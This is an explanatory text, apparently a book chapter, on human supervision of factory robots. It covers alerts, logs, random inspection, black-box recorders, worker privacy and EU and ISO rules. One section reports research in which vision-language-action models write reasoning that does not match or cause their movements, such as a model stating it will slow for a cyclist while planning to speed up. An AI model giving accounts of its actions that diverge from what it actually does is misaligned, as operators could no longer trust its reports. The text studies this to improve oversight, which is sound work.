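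The robot should also ask for help before it has failed repeatedly. In an experiment by Morales and colleagues, cited by Bahodi and colleagues, 81.3% of people were willing to help a robot they had not seen fail, but only 59.4% were willing after seeing it make two major errors. An operator can't refuse to help a robot she is responsible for, but she can leave it until she has dealt with her other tasks.

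### Limits on the number of calls

Even good messages become a burden if there are too many. Amazu and colleagues note that operators in process plants may face hundreds of alarms at once in a critical situation, and that plants still struggle to manage alarms despite industry guidelines. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, where a major fire broke out in 2005, overlapping displays made some critical alarms hard to identify.

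One common remedy is to rank alarms by urgency. Amazu and colleagues had 92 people handle emergencies in a simulated chemical plant with 80 alarms. Some participants saw alarms coloured yellow, orange or red by priority, while others saw only white ones. The group with coloured alarms and paper instructions rated the instructions slightly more helpful than the other groups did. These ratings are opinions, and they don't show that the colours helped people deal with the right alarm first.

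In the example workplace, the screwdriving arm's detector produces 11 alerts an hour. If each of these made a sound, the operator would hear a signal every four minutes, counting the mobile robot's four deliveries but not requests from the palletising arm. The screw alerts don't need a sound, because the arm can put each flagged part in a tray. The operator can then test the parts every half hour, which takes about two minutes.

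This reduces interruptions but could delay the discovery of a serious fault. If a worn driver raises the arm's failure rate to 20%, the detector flags 26 parts an hour instead of 11, and 82% of the alerts are true. A rise in the number of flagged parts can therefore indicate a fault. The system could play a single sound when the tray fills at twice the usual rate, so that she knows to stop the arm. She would rarely hear it while the arm was working normally.

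## Records and reports of what the robot did

A record of the robot's actions stays available after the shift, while an alert reaches the operator only during her shift and only if the software detects a fault. People can use the record to find faults that nobody noticed at the time and patterns that take several shifts to appear. An operator who has seen more of a robot's successes than its failures can also use it to correct her estimate of the robot's reliability. A record comes too late to keep the mobile robot from hitting her chair, so it is most useful for faults that develop slowly or recur.

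### One faulty part, from the log to a new setting

Suppose the screwdriving arm puts four screws in each part and finishes part 533 at 10:26, in a shift that began at 6:00. The sensor log records the time, hole number, torque, torque setting and motor current for every screw. In part 533, the screw in hole 3 has a torque of 1.1 newton metres, below the lower limit of 1.4. By the end of the shift, this is one of 3,840 torque readings, so nobody is likely to spot it by reading the log.

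The software compares the torque reading with the limit and adds "Part 533, hole 3, torque low" to the exception list. The arm puts the part in the tray. The operator tests the part, finds the screw loose, tightens it and marks the entry as a real fault. If the record ended there, staff would not learn why the screw was loose.

The detector from the previous section lists 89 entries in eight hours, and the operator's tests confirm 43 of them. Of those 43 parts, 26 have a fault at hole 3, whereas an even spread over four holes would give about 11. She writes this in her handover note, so her colleague on the next shift watches hole 3 and finds the same pattern. Without the note, the colleague might have seen only scattered loose screws. A technician compares the motor current for good and bad screws in that hole and concludes that the bad ones start at an angle. He slows the driver's approach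 there, which adds half a second to each part.

On the following shift, hole 3 accounts for five confirmed faults. The technician should also record the old setting, the new one, the time and the reason. Without that entry, nobody could tell which parts were made before the change, and someone who wanted to raise output might undo the change.

### Choosing a form of record

Each form of record takes a different amount of time to review. The figures below are for one shift, in which the arm finishes 960 parts.

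| Form | Amount | Time to review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw event log | 3,840 torque readings | 64 minutes at one second each | Too long to read without a question in mind |
| Exception list | 89 entries | 3 minutes at two seconds each | Omits faults the software did not detect |
| Video selection | 89 clips of 10 seconds | 15 minutes | Shows only what the camera could see |
| Plain-language summary | One paragraph | Under a minute | May omit or invent a detail |
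| Random inspection | 20 parts | 7 minutes at 20 seconds each | Often misses rare faults |

The raw log is mainly for technicians. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends recording all the data from a run, because a lot can happen quickly and supervising a robot is stressful. An engineer can then move back and forth through the run with a slider, view a 3D reconstruction and plot the controller's variables without having to watch a live robot.

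Video clips are quicker to understand, but if every clip comes from the exception list, the viewer sees only suspected faults and may conclude that the arm performs worse than it does. Including a few clips from random moments would correct that, and might also show a fault that set off no alert.

### Inspecting finished parts at random

If a share *f* of the parts is faulty, a randomly chosen part is good with probability 1 − f, and *n* such parts are all good with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one faulty part is therefore

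1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 5% of parts faulty and 20 tests, the chance of finding at least one bad part is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The operator would find nothing wrong in more than a third of her shifts, even though the arm makes 48 bad parts in each. She would need 59 tests, or about 20 minutes, to have a 95% chance of finding a bad part. If the fault rate were 1%, 20 tests would find a bad part only 18% of the time.

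A sample with no errors is therefore weak evidence that an arm is reliable. An arm that gets 14% of its parts wrong still has a 5% chance of passing 20 tests in a row.

The formula assumes that a test reveals every fault. If the operator only looks at the parts and recognises half of the bad ones, her chance of finding a bad part among 20 falls from 64% to 40%. She also has to spread the tests over the shift, because a box of bad screws might spoil one hour's work, and testing 20 parts in a row from another hour would not reveal it.

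Test results become more useful when operators combine them across shifts. If the fault rate is about 5%, an estimate from 20 tests has a typical error of almost 5 percentage points. With 200 tests from ten shifts, the error falls to about 1.5 points. To estimate the rate, operators have to record the tests that find no fault as well as those that do.

### Faults that never reach the exception list

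The operator's list of 43 confirmed faults is not enough to determine what share of bad parts the detector catches. The list would look much the same if the arm made 48 bad parts and the detector caught 90% of them, or if the arm made 86 and the detector caught half. In the first case, 5 bad parts would have left the bench unnoticed, and in the second, 43.

Testing parts that the software passed can show the operator whether she has the better detector or the worse one. In 100 such parts, she would find 0.6 bad ones on average with the better detector and 5 with the worse one. She should therefore use some of her 20 daily tests on parts that the software passed.

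The same gap can affect safety. At the plant where Wanda Holbrook died, a log would have recorded the apparently false signal from the fixture sensors as an ordinary "empty" reading, and an exception list would probably have contained nothing.

### Experiments on explaining failures

When a robot reports a fault, the wording can affect whether a person finds the remedy. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) asked 70 people to identify why a simulated robot had failed to move an object in a kitchen and to choose a solution. One group got no explanation. The others got a sentence that named the failed action, with or without its context and the last action the robot had completed. For example, the robot might report that it could not find an object, that the object was hidden from view, and that it had finished scanning the area.

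People who were given context were better at identifying the cause (p = 0.0012) and the solution (p = 0.007) than people who got no explanation. Das and colleagues concluded that context and history together worked best, particularly for internal faults that people couldn't see in the pictures. The evidence for history is weaker. People who got it did better than people who got no explanation, but that doesn't show that history adds anything to a sentence that already gives the context.

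Das and colleagues then trained software to write the full explanations and tested it in an office it had not encountered. Its sentences were right about 82% of the time on average. Among 41 new participants, those who read sentences from the best version did about as well as those who read handwritten ones, though groups of 12 to 15 people are too small to rule out a real difference. The software sometimes confused an object that was too far away with one that was too close to its neighbours. In a factory, that mistake could lead an operator to move the wrong thing.

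In these experiments, a failure counted only if one of the robot's actions returned an error, so a loose screw that the arm recorded as finished would have produced no explanation.

In *REFLECT*, Liu, Bahety and Song (2023) used software to look for the failure in the record afterwards. The software turns camera images, sounds and robot data into a list of key events, and notes the situation at the end of each step of the task. A language model then checks whether the robot achieved each step. If a step failed, the model searches the earlier events for the cause. In one example, a robot tried to put a pot on a stove at 44 seconds with nothing in its gripper, and the software traced this to a sound of something falling at 36 seconds. If every step succeeded but the task still failed, the model looks for a mistake in the plan.

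Liu and colleagues tested a method for explaining robot failures. In simulations that supplied perfect object recognition, human evaluators accepted 88.4% of its explanations for errors in carrying out a plan and 84.2% for errors in the plan itself. For 30 failures by a real arm in a toy kitchen, they accepted 68.8% and 78.6%, respectively. Without sound, acceptance of the real-arm explanations for errors in carrying out a plan fell from 68.8% to 50%. Liu and colleagues say the method is less effective for low-level control failures. These would include most loose screws, which look normal and may sound normal, so the record would have to include a torque reading.

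### Robots that describe their own steps

More recent systems use language models to describe a robot's work as it happens or to answer questions about it. They do better when they can read the robot's internal data. In tests reported in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026), a model with that access correctly explained every failure to locate an object. It was right about 79% of the time on errors in the robot's record of its surroundings, and 78% on how to recover. A model that had only images did considerably worse in every test.

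Access to the data didn't prevent all mistakes. In an early trial, the model wrongly concluded that a greenish mug was in the robot's record because the record contained a green apple. A similar error in a shift summary would read as smoothly as the true statements around it. Each statement should therefore link to the log entries that support it, so that the operator can check the few statements that affect her decisions.

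There is less evidence on how such descriptions affect their readers. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026), which ties a model's sentences to a structured store of facts, leaves the effect on trust to future experiments. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) tested users with a robot guide dog that explained its route. People who were more satisfied with the explanations also trusted the robot more, and they tended to prefer a moderate number of explanations to frequent ones. Neither finding shows that their trust matched the robot's reliability.

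### Whether the account matches the cause

Some vision-language-action models write out their reasoning before they move the robot. If a model would have moved the same way whatever it had written, engineers would be wrong to store this text as an explanation of the movement.

A robot's written plan can differ from the movement it makes. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that correctly plans to pick up a can of soup but then grasps the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, its written plans were always right and most failures came from its movements, so a log of the plans would not have revealed those failures. Wu and colleagues had the software simulate several possible movements and carry out the one that best fitted the plan, which raised success on familiar tasks by 8%.

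In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) measured such mismatches in driving models. They checked whether the text fitted the scene, whether its steps followed from each other and whether the planned path fitted the text. Only 27.7% of the accounts from their starting model passed every check. Further training for accurate paths raised this to 43.4%, and training that also rewarded consistency raised it to 61.4%, though it slightly reduced accuracy. When the researchers added a cyclist to the picture, the model trained only for accuracy wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up.

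Even an account that matches the robot's movement may not describe what caused it. Foutter and colleagues point out that a model can compute the movement in another way and produce text that happens to agree with it. A stronger test is to change only the text and see whether the movement changes.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Reasoning Helps Action* and got opposite results from two models. One, a driving model, approached a junction where the light for going straight was green but the left-turn arrow was yellow. Its reasoning mentioned only the green light, and it kept going. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with text about the yellow arrow, the model slowed to a stop. Software that corrected the model's reasoning as it wrote reduced collisions by 30.4% on the 300 hardest of 888 simulated drives. The text evidently had some influence on this model's movement.

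With a robot-arm model, the same method raised the share of correct statements about whether the gripper held an object from 69.3% to 90.2%. The test used scenes where the model had contradicted itself, so 69.3% isn't its normal accuracy. The model's success rate over 1,509 simulated attempts remained largely unchanged. Karnik and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on the same model, in which the movements depended on which object the text named but not on the order of the steps or on words for positions. An operator might therefore learn something about the cause of a movement from an entry such as "picking up the carton", but perhaps not from "placing it on the left because the right side is full".

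Timing may matter too. *Fast ECoT* (2025) measured how much a robot's movement changed if the model had to act before finishing its reasoning. Movement generally depended less on the reasoning text when the model reasoned in the background to save time.

These results come from driving and household tasks, mostly in simulation, so a factory would have to run the substitution test on its own controller. Until then, it should label the text as controller output and store the measurements with it. If the text describes the gripper as holding a carton but the measurements show that the fingers have closed completely, the software can flag the contradiction without knowing what caused the movement.

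### A flight recorder for robots

An investigation needs measurements that nobody thought to look at during the shift. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They argued that investigators need one to find out how and why a robot caused an accident and who is responsible.

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft standard. The recorder stores the robot's identity, the person responsible for it and a series of records with the date and time. These can include:

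- sensor readings and battery level
- the position the software requested from each motor and the position it reached
- each decision, with a reason if there is one
- commands from users and the robot's replies
- still pictures and sound clips

In the draft standard for an Ethical Black Box, data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording can't affect the robot's behaviour. The draft suggests recording movements and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds, pictures every 10 seconds and commands whenever they occur. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest. According to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022), the project built and tested recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO.

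Winfield and colleagues wrote the draft for social robots, and a factory would have to change it. An arm that moves at 2 metres per second travels 4 metres between records, so a collision could begin and end without appearing in the movement data. At the suggested rates, the recorder writes 2,160 records an hour, and one with room for 10,000 would start overwriting its oldest data after about four and a half hours. An emergency stop should therefore lock the records from the minutes around it.

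The decision field is optional in the draft, but it could be the most valuable one for revealing hidden state. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) gives an example of a possible entry. A robot stopped because it had detected a worker at 1.5 metres, and the log also recorded that it would have slowed down instead of stopping if the distance had been at least 2 metres. An engineer can test that statement by replaying the scene with a different distance. At Holbrook's plant, an entry such as "loading, fixture empty" would have shown which reading the robot acted on, whereas the court could only describe what apparently happened. A picture of the fixture taken at the same moment would have shown that the reading was wrong.

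A factory needs people's accounts as well as recorded data, because a recorder can't show what a person saw or intended. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged an accident with volunteers, one of whom wore a powered frame that supports the upper body. Other volunteers investigated by interviewing the victim and witnesses and comparing their accounts with the recorded data.

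### The cost to workers

Records of what a robot did also contain information about the people around it. The mobile robot's scanner detects whether the operator is at her bench, so its log would show whether she was there at each of its 32 deliveries in a shift. The exception list shows how long she took to test each part, and the arm's log shows every time she stopped it. A manager could use these records to score her performance without installing new cameras.

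The data is still worth keeping. If a customer found a loose screw six months after delivery, the torque log would show which other products to recall. Records can also protect an operator whose employer claims she ignored a warning, by showing that her screen never displayed one. They would also help researchers, who so far have had to work from accident descriptions of a few sentences.

The strongest reason for limits is that surveillance could weaken oversight. An operator who expects her employer to count every stop against her may hesitate before pressing the button, and may leave a near miss out of her handover note. This is an inference from her incentives, and none of the work on recorders described here measured it. Stored data can also leak. *Embodied AI* (2025) recommends that standards require black boxes covering the minutes before an accident, but warns that they give attackers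 another place to steal data from. It leaves the conflict between accountability and privacy to future discussion. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) had already listed privacy as an open question, along with what to record and over what period.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) suggests a compromise for software agents, which is to keep complete logs for a set period and extend it if an investigation needs them. A factory could set a different period for each kind of data, as long as it keeps whatever logs the law requires. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act has logging requirements for high-risk systems. Torque readings and settings reveal little about the operator, and a shift's worth takes up less than a megabyte if each reading needs 100 bytes, so the factory could keep them for years. Pictures taken every 10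 seconds show the operator throughout the shift and take up about 885 megabytes at the file size in the draft standard's example. The factory could delete those after a week unless someone reports an incident, but it would then have no pictures of an injury that a worker reports later.

Removing names from the log would do little to protect the operator, because only one person works at the bench and anyone with the staff rota can match a logged time to her. Her protection depends more on who may open the records and on a rule, agreed with the workers beforehand, against using them to rate individuals.

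## Oversight in factories and the rules that govern it

Which displays, alerts and logs the bench operator gets depends on how her employer organises the work and what the law requires manufacturers to build. Companies readily publish how fast a new robot works, but often don't say who watches it or who can stop it.

### Fenced cells and shared stations

In a fenced cell, a line operator usually watches the robot through the fence or on a screen. If the gate has an interlock, opening the gate sends the robot a stop command. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires this of interlocked gates. If someone could otherwise reach parts that are still moving, the gate must also stay locked until the danger has passed. Makers must design guards to block the view of production as little as possible.

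Opening a gate may not stop every robot that can reach the person inside. At the plant where Wanda Holbrook died, requesting entry to one zone left the neighbouring zones running. The regulation requires stop controls to be able to stop related equipment too if leaving it running would be dangerous.

Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) lists safety scanners, light curtains and the robot's own safety functions as alternatives to a fence around a robot cell. These give the operator a clearer view of the robot but a poorer idea of where the danger begins because, unlike a fence, the edge of a scanner's field is invisible unless someone paints it on the floor.

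At a shared station, the co-worker watches the robot between her own tasks. The regulation requires each workstation to have a control that stops some or all of the machine's functions, so she can stop the robot herself. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) describes three ways to protect her. With hand guiding, she moves the arm, so she knows where it is going. The other two, speed and separation monitoring and power and force limiting, protect her even if she doesn't see the robot coming.

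### Remote staff who answer robots' requests

Plus One Robotics makes vision software for robot arms that pick parcels, and its employees help those robots remotely. This account of the service comes from the vendor itself, whose chief executive, Erik Nieves, described it to the trade publication Robotics 24/7 in 2024.

The software normally picks parcels without help. When its confidence falls below a threshold, it sends a request to a remote employee, whom the company calls a crew chief. She sees the robot's view and tells it which parcel to pick next. This usually takes about six seconds, because she only has to choose a parcel and doesn't have to work out why the robot stopped.

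Nieves doesn't expect interventions to get much shorter, so one person can supervise more robots only if the robots request help less often. He said the arms have to make at least 25 picks a minute. At that rate, a robot that requests help once in 100 picks (an assumed figure) runs for 240 seconds between requests. With 6-second interventions, the fan-out formula gives 240/6 + 1 = 41 robots per person. Halving the number of requests would raise this to 81. Both figures leave out waiting time and assume the supervisor is always busy.

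The crew chief sees only the picks that the software is unsure about. If each robot also makes one confident mistake in 1,000 picks, 41 robots make about 60 such mistakes an hour, and none of them triggers a request. Plus One tries to catch some of these mistakes with a second camera that checks whether each parcel has landed in the right position. The camera can also detect when the arm has picked up two parcels at once. For the parcel carrier DHL, Plus One set up the conveyor to run backwards and drop such pairs into a bin. An employee on site then sorts them by hand while the robot keeps working.

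Nieves did not say whether a crew chief can stop a robot that is about to cause damage, or who else can. Someone who can choose a parcel for a robot may not be able to stop its arm, so a factory that buys remote help should check whether the service includes both.

A supervisor in a control room may also depend on a mobile robot for her view of the plant. Siemens' *Humanoids loading crates and robot dogs sniffing out gas leaks* (2026) describes ANYmal, a four-legged robot that inspects chemical and energy plants. Its infrared cameras measure the temperature of pumps and motors, and it can detect gas leaks from sounds that people can't hear. Remote operators receive information that a colleague on site would miss. But the system filters the data before sending it, so they see only what its designers considered relevant. Siemens does not say who monitors the robot or who can stop it.

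### The Siemens humanoid trial

Siemens (2026) announced a test of the HMND 01 Alpha, a wheeled humanoid robot made by the British company Humanoid. For two weeks, the robot moved containers at Siemens' electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. The Next Web (2026) reported that it took them from storage stacks to conveyor belts and placed them at pickup points for workers. It moved 60 containers an hour, ran for more than eight hours a day and succeeded in more than 90% of its attempts to pick up and place a container.

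If 60 is the number of attempts per hour, a success rate just above 90% would mean almost six failures an hour, about as many as the screwdriving arm has in the example workplace. Siemens did not disclose whether the robot tried again after a failure or whether a person had to pick up the container. If each failure took an operator two minutes to sort out, six an hour would take up a fifth of the operator's time. At a success rate of 99%, failures would take up 2%.

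Siemens also did not disclose who watched the robot, what they could see or who could stop it. The workers at the pickup points saw the containers arrive. They would probably have noticed a missing one, but not a near-collision at the storage stacks.

Siemens reports that Jack Technology, a Chinese maker of industrial sewing machines, ordered 2,000 humanoid robots for clothing production in 2026. Siemens calls this the first large-scale deployment of humanoids in that industry, but gives no details of how people will supervise the robots.

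#### Stopping a robot that has to balance

The HMND 01 Alpha has wheels, so it can probably stand without power. A robot on two legs would fall over, so cutting its power is not a safe way to stop it. Such a robot, if 1.7 metres tall, could fall on anyone within about 1.7 metres, which is farther than the 1.1 metres of separation calculated earlier for an arm.

The European Union's regulation normally requires a machine to cut the power to its motors once it has stopped. When a machine has an operational reason to keep the power on, its control system must monitor and maintain the stop. A robot that has to balance would therefore stand still with its power on, and the operator could not tell by looking whether it had stopped for her safety or was about to take a step.

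An emergency stop must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and it may trigger protective movements where necessary. For example, a two-legged robot might crouch before its power goes off. An operator who presses the button and then sees the robot move may think the stop has failed, so she needs to know about this movement beforehand.

### ISO 10218 and its US counterpart

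Part 1 of the international standard for industrial robots covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its use in a particular application or cell. In the 2025 edition, Part 1 grew from 50 pages to 95 and Part 2 from 72 to 223. According to Machine Design, the main change is that the new edition explicitly states requirements that careful readers had to infer from the old one.

The US version, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, follows the international text and adds a Part 3 for companies that use robots. It also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". ANSI explains that the robot is only one component of the interaction with people. For example, an arm that can safely bump into a worker becomes dangerous if someone fits it with a blade.

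Both parts of the international standard have a short clause on status indication and warning devices. In Part 2, the clause takes up less than a page, compared with about five pages each for safety functions and safeguards (ISO, 2025). In Part 1, it shares a page with several other clauses (ISO, 2025). This suggests that the standard relies more on stopping the robot than on informing the operator, although length is a crude measure because a single sentence can impose a strict duty.

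ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* explains that a robot should have a mode selector that can be locked in each position, with every position clearly identifiable. An operator at the selector can therefore see one part of the robot's hidden state, whether it is in automatic or manual mode, but not what it is waiting for. A manufacturer may use access codes instead of a switch, in which case the operator would need a screen to find out the mode.

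Part 2 also has a clause on the emergency stop's "span of control", meaning which machines a given button stops. An operator working with three robots has to know this before she needs the button. Otherwise she may stop the screwdriving arm while the mobile robot keeps moving towards her.

The 2025 edition also adds a "normal stop", which IBF Solutions describes as a way to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. This could also make records more useful, since investigators can learn little about emergencies from a log of emergency stops if people press the button whenever they want to clear a carton.

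Mobile robots need other standards as well. Part 2 appears not to cover mobility when a factory mounts an arm on a mobile platform, according to Standards Australia's summary, *ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025). A robot like the one in Erlangen both handles objects and drives, so a buyer would have to check which standard covers each function.

### What the Machinery Regulation lets operators see

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe. The regulation binds manufacturers, including companies that build machines for their own use. Several of its general requirements affect what an operator can observe.

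| Requirement | What the operator can find out | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators needed for safe operation, readable from the control position | The robot's status while she is at the controls | Its status while she is working behind it |
| A view of the danger zones from each control position, or controls that prevent a start while someone is inside, or else a warning before the start | Whether someone is in the way, if the maker chooses to provide the view | The robot's next movement |
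| Warning devices that the operator can check at any time | Whether a silent buzzer still works | Faults that trigger no warning |

The regulation's requirements are mandatory, but if current technology does not allow a maker to meet them fully, the maker must come as close as possible.

#### Planned actions

One requirement in the regulation comes close to a duty to reveal hidden state. Where relevant, a machine with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and varying levels of autonomy must communicate its planned actions (what it is going to do and why) to operators in a way they can understand.

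The duty would not have helped Wanda Holbrook, because the robot that killed her followed a fixed program. It leaves out ordinary industrial robots, although their next movement can be just as hard to see. It may also leave out some learned controllers. The regulation's list of definitions has no entry for "self-evolving", so a maker could argue that a controller stops evolving once its training is over.

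The duty to explain why a robot will act is also risky, because the stated reason may not be the real one, and this requirement is only that operators can understand the explanation. A maker should test whether the reason is true before displaying it.

#### Mobile robots and their supervisors

The regulation requires the most oversight for autonomous mobile machinery, which can drive and work without an operator's constant control. Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function", a device that lets a person receive information and alerts at a distance and give a few commands. The device must give the supervisor "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in its working area, and alert her to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need her intervention. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is off.

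This requires much more than a status lamp. In the example workplace, it would apply to the mobile robot but not to the screwdriving arm or the palletising arm. The mobile robot's supervisor would need a device that showed the robot's location, even while the robot was behind the bench operator's back. It is less clear whether "operation" includes the robot's next destination or its scanner's detection of the operator.

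The regulation defines supervision as "non permanent", so no one has to watch all the time. It also sets no limit on the number of machines per supervisor. A company could give one supervisor complete information about 50 robots, but she would have time to look at only a few of them.

Her commands are limited to starting the machine, stopping it or moving it to a safe position and state. The device may allow these actions only when she can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. This condition makes sense for starting and moving the machine but, read literally, it would also prevent her from stopping a robot after its camera had failed. A safer design would stop the robot automatically when the picture disappears.

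The regulation requires the machine to perform its safety functions by itself, even when it is following a supervisor's command, so preventing collisions does not depend on the supervisor. The machine must also work in an enclosed zone or detect nearby people and obstacles, or do both if the risks require it.

#### Logs that operators need not see

The regulation requires machines to keep two kinds of safety record. The first covers interventions and the versions of safety software installed since the machine went on sale or into use, and must be kept for five years after each installation. The second covers the decisions of software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines with varying autonomy, and must be kept for one year.

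Both records exist "exclusively" to show authorities, after a reasoned request, that the machine meets the requirements. These clauses give an operator no right to see the records. If the mobile robot stopped short of her chair three times in one shift, its maker could comply with the clauses without telling her why.

The records also have gaps. The second kind would not cover the false "empty" reading at Holbrook's plant, because that line ran an ordinary program. Neither clause requires a torque log for quality control. A factory that wants a useful history of the robot's actions therefore has to ask for one when it buys the machine.

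#### Lockout

Lockout means cutting off a machine's energy and locking the switch so that nobody can turn it back on while someone is inside. It protects a technician who doesn't know what the robot is waiting for, because no command or sensor signal can start the motors without energy.

The regulation requires machinery to have clearly marked isolators that disconnect every energy source. People must be able to lock an isolator if reconnection could endanger someone, or if the operator can't check, from every point she has access to, that the energy is still off. The second condition addresses partial observability, since the maker has to provide a way to lock the switch if a technician behind the palletising arm can't see it.

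An operator working on an arm that has been disconnected from its power supply doesn't need to see its next command, and the manufacturer doesn't have to show it. Energy stored in the machine can still move it, so the regulation requires a safe way to release that energy. Some circuits may stay connected, for example to hold up a part, but the manufacturer must then take special steps to protect the operator.

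Lockout doesn't work for every repair. A technician steering a jammed arm out of the way needs the arm to have power. If the machine has to run with a guard open or a protective device off, the regulation normally requires a special mode. In that mode, dangerous movements continue only while the technician holds down a control, the machine blocks other modes, and nothing that happens to a sensor can start a movement. The last condition addresses the kind of accident described in OSHA's manual, in which a worker cleaned a light-beam reflector and was still within reach when the arm moved.

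The regulation makes manufacturers provide the isolator and the special mode. The employer is responsible for making sure that people use them and have enough time to do so.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including human oversight under Article 14. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. As a result, most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery.

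The European Commission must instead add the relevant requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. They must reflect the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14. Until the Commission publishes them, makers can't know exactly which displays or controls machines will need to meet the oversight requirement. If the Commission takes until the deadline, the Machinery Regulation will apply for more than 18 months without them.

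Industry and labour advocates disagree about the change. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from a technology industry association, welcomes the end of double assessments and estimates that a typical small or medium-sized company would save up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that rules written for AI systems meant to protect workers no longer apply directly to machinery, even though workers can die if such a system fails.

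The move itself need not delay protection. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, reports that the same law postponed the high-risk rules for Annex I products by 12 months. The Commission's deadline for machinery matches the new date. The greater risk is that the additions will be weaker than the rules they replace. EUROGIP also concludes that the effect will depend on the additions' precise content.

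Even strong additions would cover only some of the AI in a factory. EUROGIP's examples are systems with a role in safety, such as camera systems that detect people or automatic anti-collision devices. A learned controller that only chooses parts from a bin would probably fall outside the additions unless it also affected safety. The oversight requirement would then apply mainly to systems that have to act faster than a person can, and might not cover the slower quality faults that an operator has time to correct.

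### How much human supervision to keep

People disagree about how much a factory should rely on human supervision in the long run, partly because they have different kinds of faults in mind. A person can help a stuck parcel robot in six seconds but can't prevent a collision that happens in half a second.

#### A permanent human backstop

Nieves argues that warehouses will always need people because the goods keep changing. He told Robotics 24/7 that even if the software had learned every product in a warehouse, fully automatic operation would work for about two days before a new package arrived, or a familiar product in different wrapping.

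People can also recognise when a robot should not finish its task. Nieves gives the example of a box that bursts open. The robot might put each loose item on the conveyor, even though the sorting machine can handle only whole parcels. Plus One removes some human interventions from its training data so that the software doesn't learn to continue when it should leave the problem to a person.

Plus One sells human assistance, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument doesn't depend on its service. By comparing the torque setting with the work order, the bench operator also catches a mistake that the arm can miss.

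A human support service needs spare capacity, though. Suppose one person supports 200 parcel robots, each making 25 picks a minute and requesting help once every 10,000 picks. If each request takes six seconds, the requests fill 5% of her time. If new packaging reaches all the robots at once and raises the rate to one request every 100 picks, the work would occupy about five people. A company that staffed the service for an average day would have only one person to handle it, and most of the robots would be waiting for help.

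A factory could test whether it needs a backstop by recording how often people change the outcome, including for faults the robot didn't report. If requests stayed close to zero through a year of new products, and random inspections found few missed faults, a permanent backstop would be hard to justify. If requests jumped with every new package, Nieves would have a good case.

#### Less supervision as reliability improves

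Supervision takes time from other work, and it makes little sense to watch a proven robot as closely as a new one. A factory could start with frequent checks and reduce them for each task as the robot's results on that task show it is reliable. It could then keep checking the difficult hole in a part after it had stopped checking the easy ones.

Evidence about common faults takes fairly few tests to gather. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of parts are faulty, the operator needs 299 random tests in a row without a fault, which takes 15 shifts at 20 tests a shift. Showing that fewer than 0.1% are faulty takes 2,995 tests, or 150 shifts.

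Showing that accidents are rare takes far more evidence. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, then after *T* hours without one we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*T* per hour. If the robot in Erlangen worked eight hours a day for ten days without injuring anyone, we could conclude with that confidence only that it injures someone less than about once every 27 hours on average, which would not justify removing a supervisor.

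To show a rate below one accident in 100,000 hours, a company would need 300,000 accident-free hours. A fleet of 2,000 robots, the number Jack Technology ordered, could log those hours in 19 eight-hour shifts. But the calculation works only if the robots do similar work under similar conditions and run the same software, and if someone records every accident. A software update could make much of the evidence out of date. If people also watched the robots closely during those hours, the result would show only that the robots were safe under supervision.

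The case for reducing supervision would be stronger if factories removed checks in small steps and compared the results with similar lines that kept them. Random inspections would have to continue on all the lines, because otherwise a line with fewer checks could look better only because fewer of its faults were found. If the inspections found more missed faults after an update or a change of product, the factory would have to restore the checks.

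Under the Machinery Regulation, a company may reduce how often a person looks at autonomous mobile machines, but where the regulation requires a supervisory function, the company can't run the machines with that function switched off.

#### Engineered protection

The third position is to design robots so that nobody's safety depends on an operator paying attention. The European Union's regulation largely supports this. A maker must first remove a hazard or reduce it through design, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risk. Emergency stops may back up other protection but not replace it. Under the regulation, makers should also avoid work that requires long periods of concentrated monitoring, which fits Bainbridge's warning.

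The argument is very strong for fast hazards. A scanner can stop a robot while the operator is looking at her own hands, and it works as well in the eighth hour of a shift as in the first.

But a safety function can protect only against hazards that engineers have anticipated, and the operator may not notice when it fails. Suppose the mobile robot's scanner fails to detect her once in 10,000 deliveries. At 32 deliveries a shift, that is about one failure every 312 shifts. A year of successful stops would give her good reason to trust the scanner but little information about this risk.

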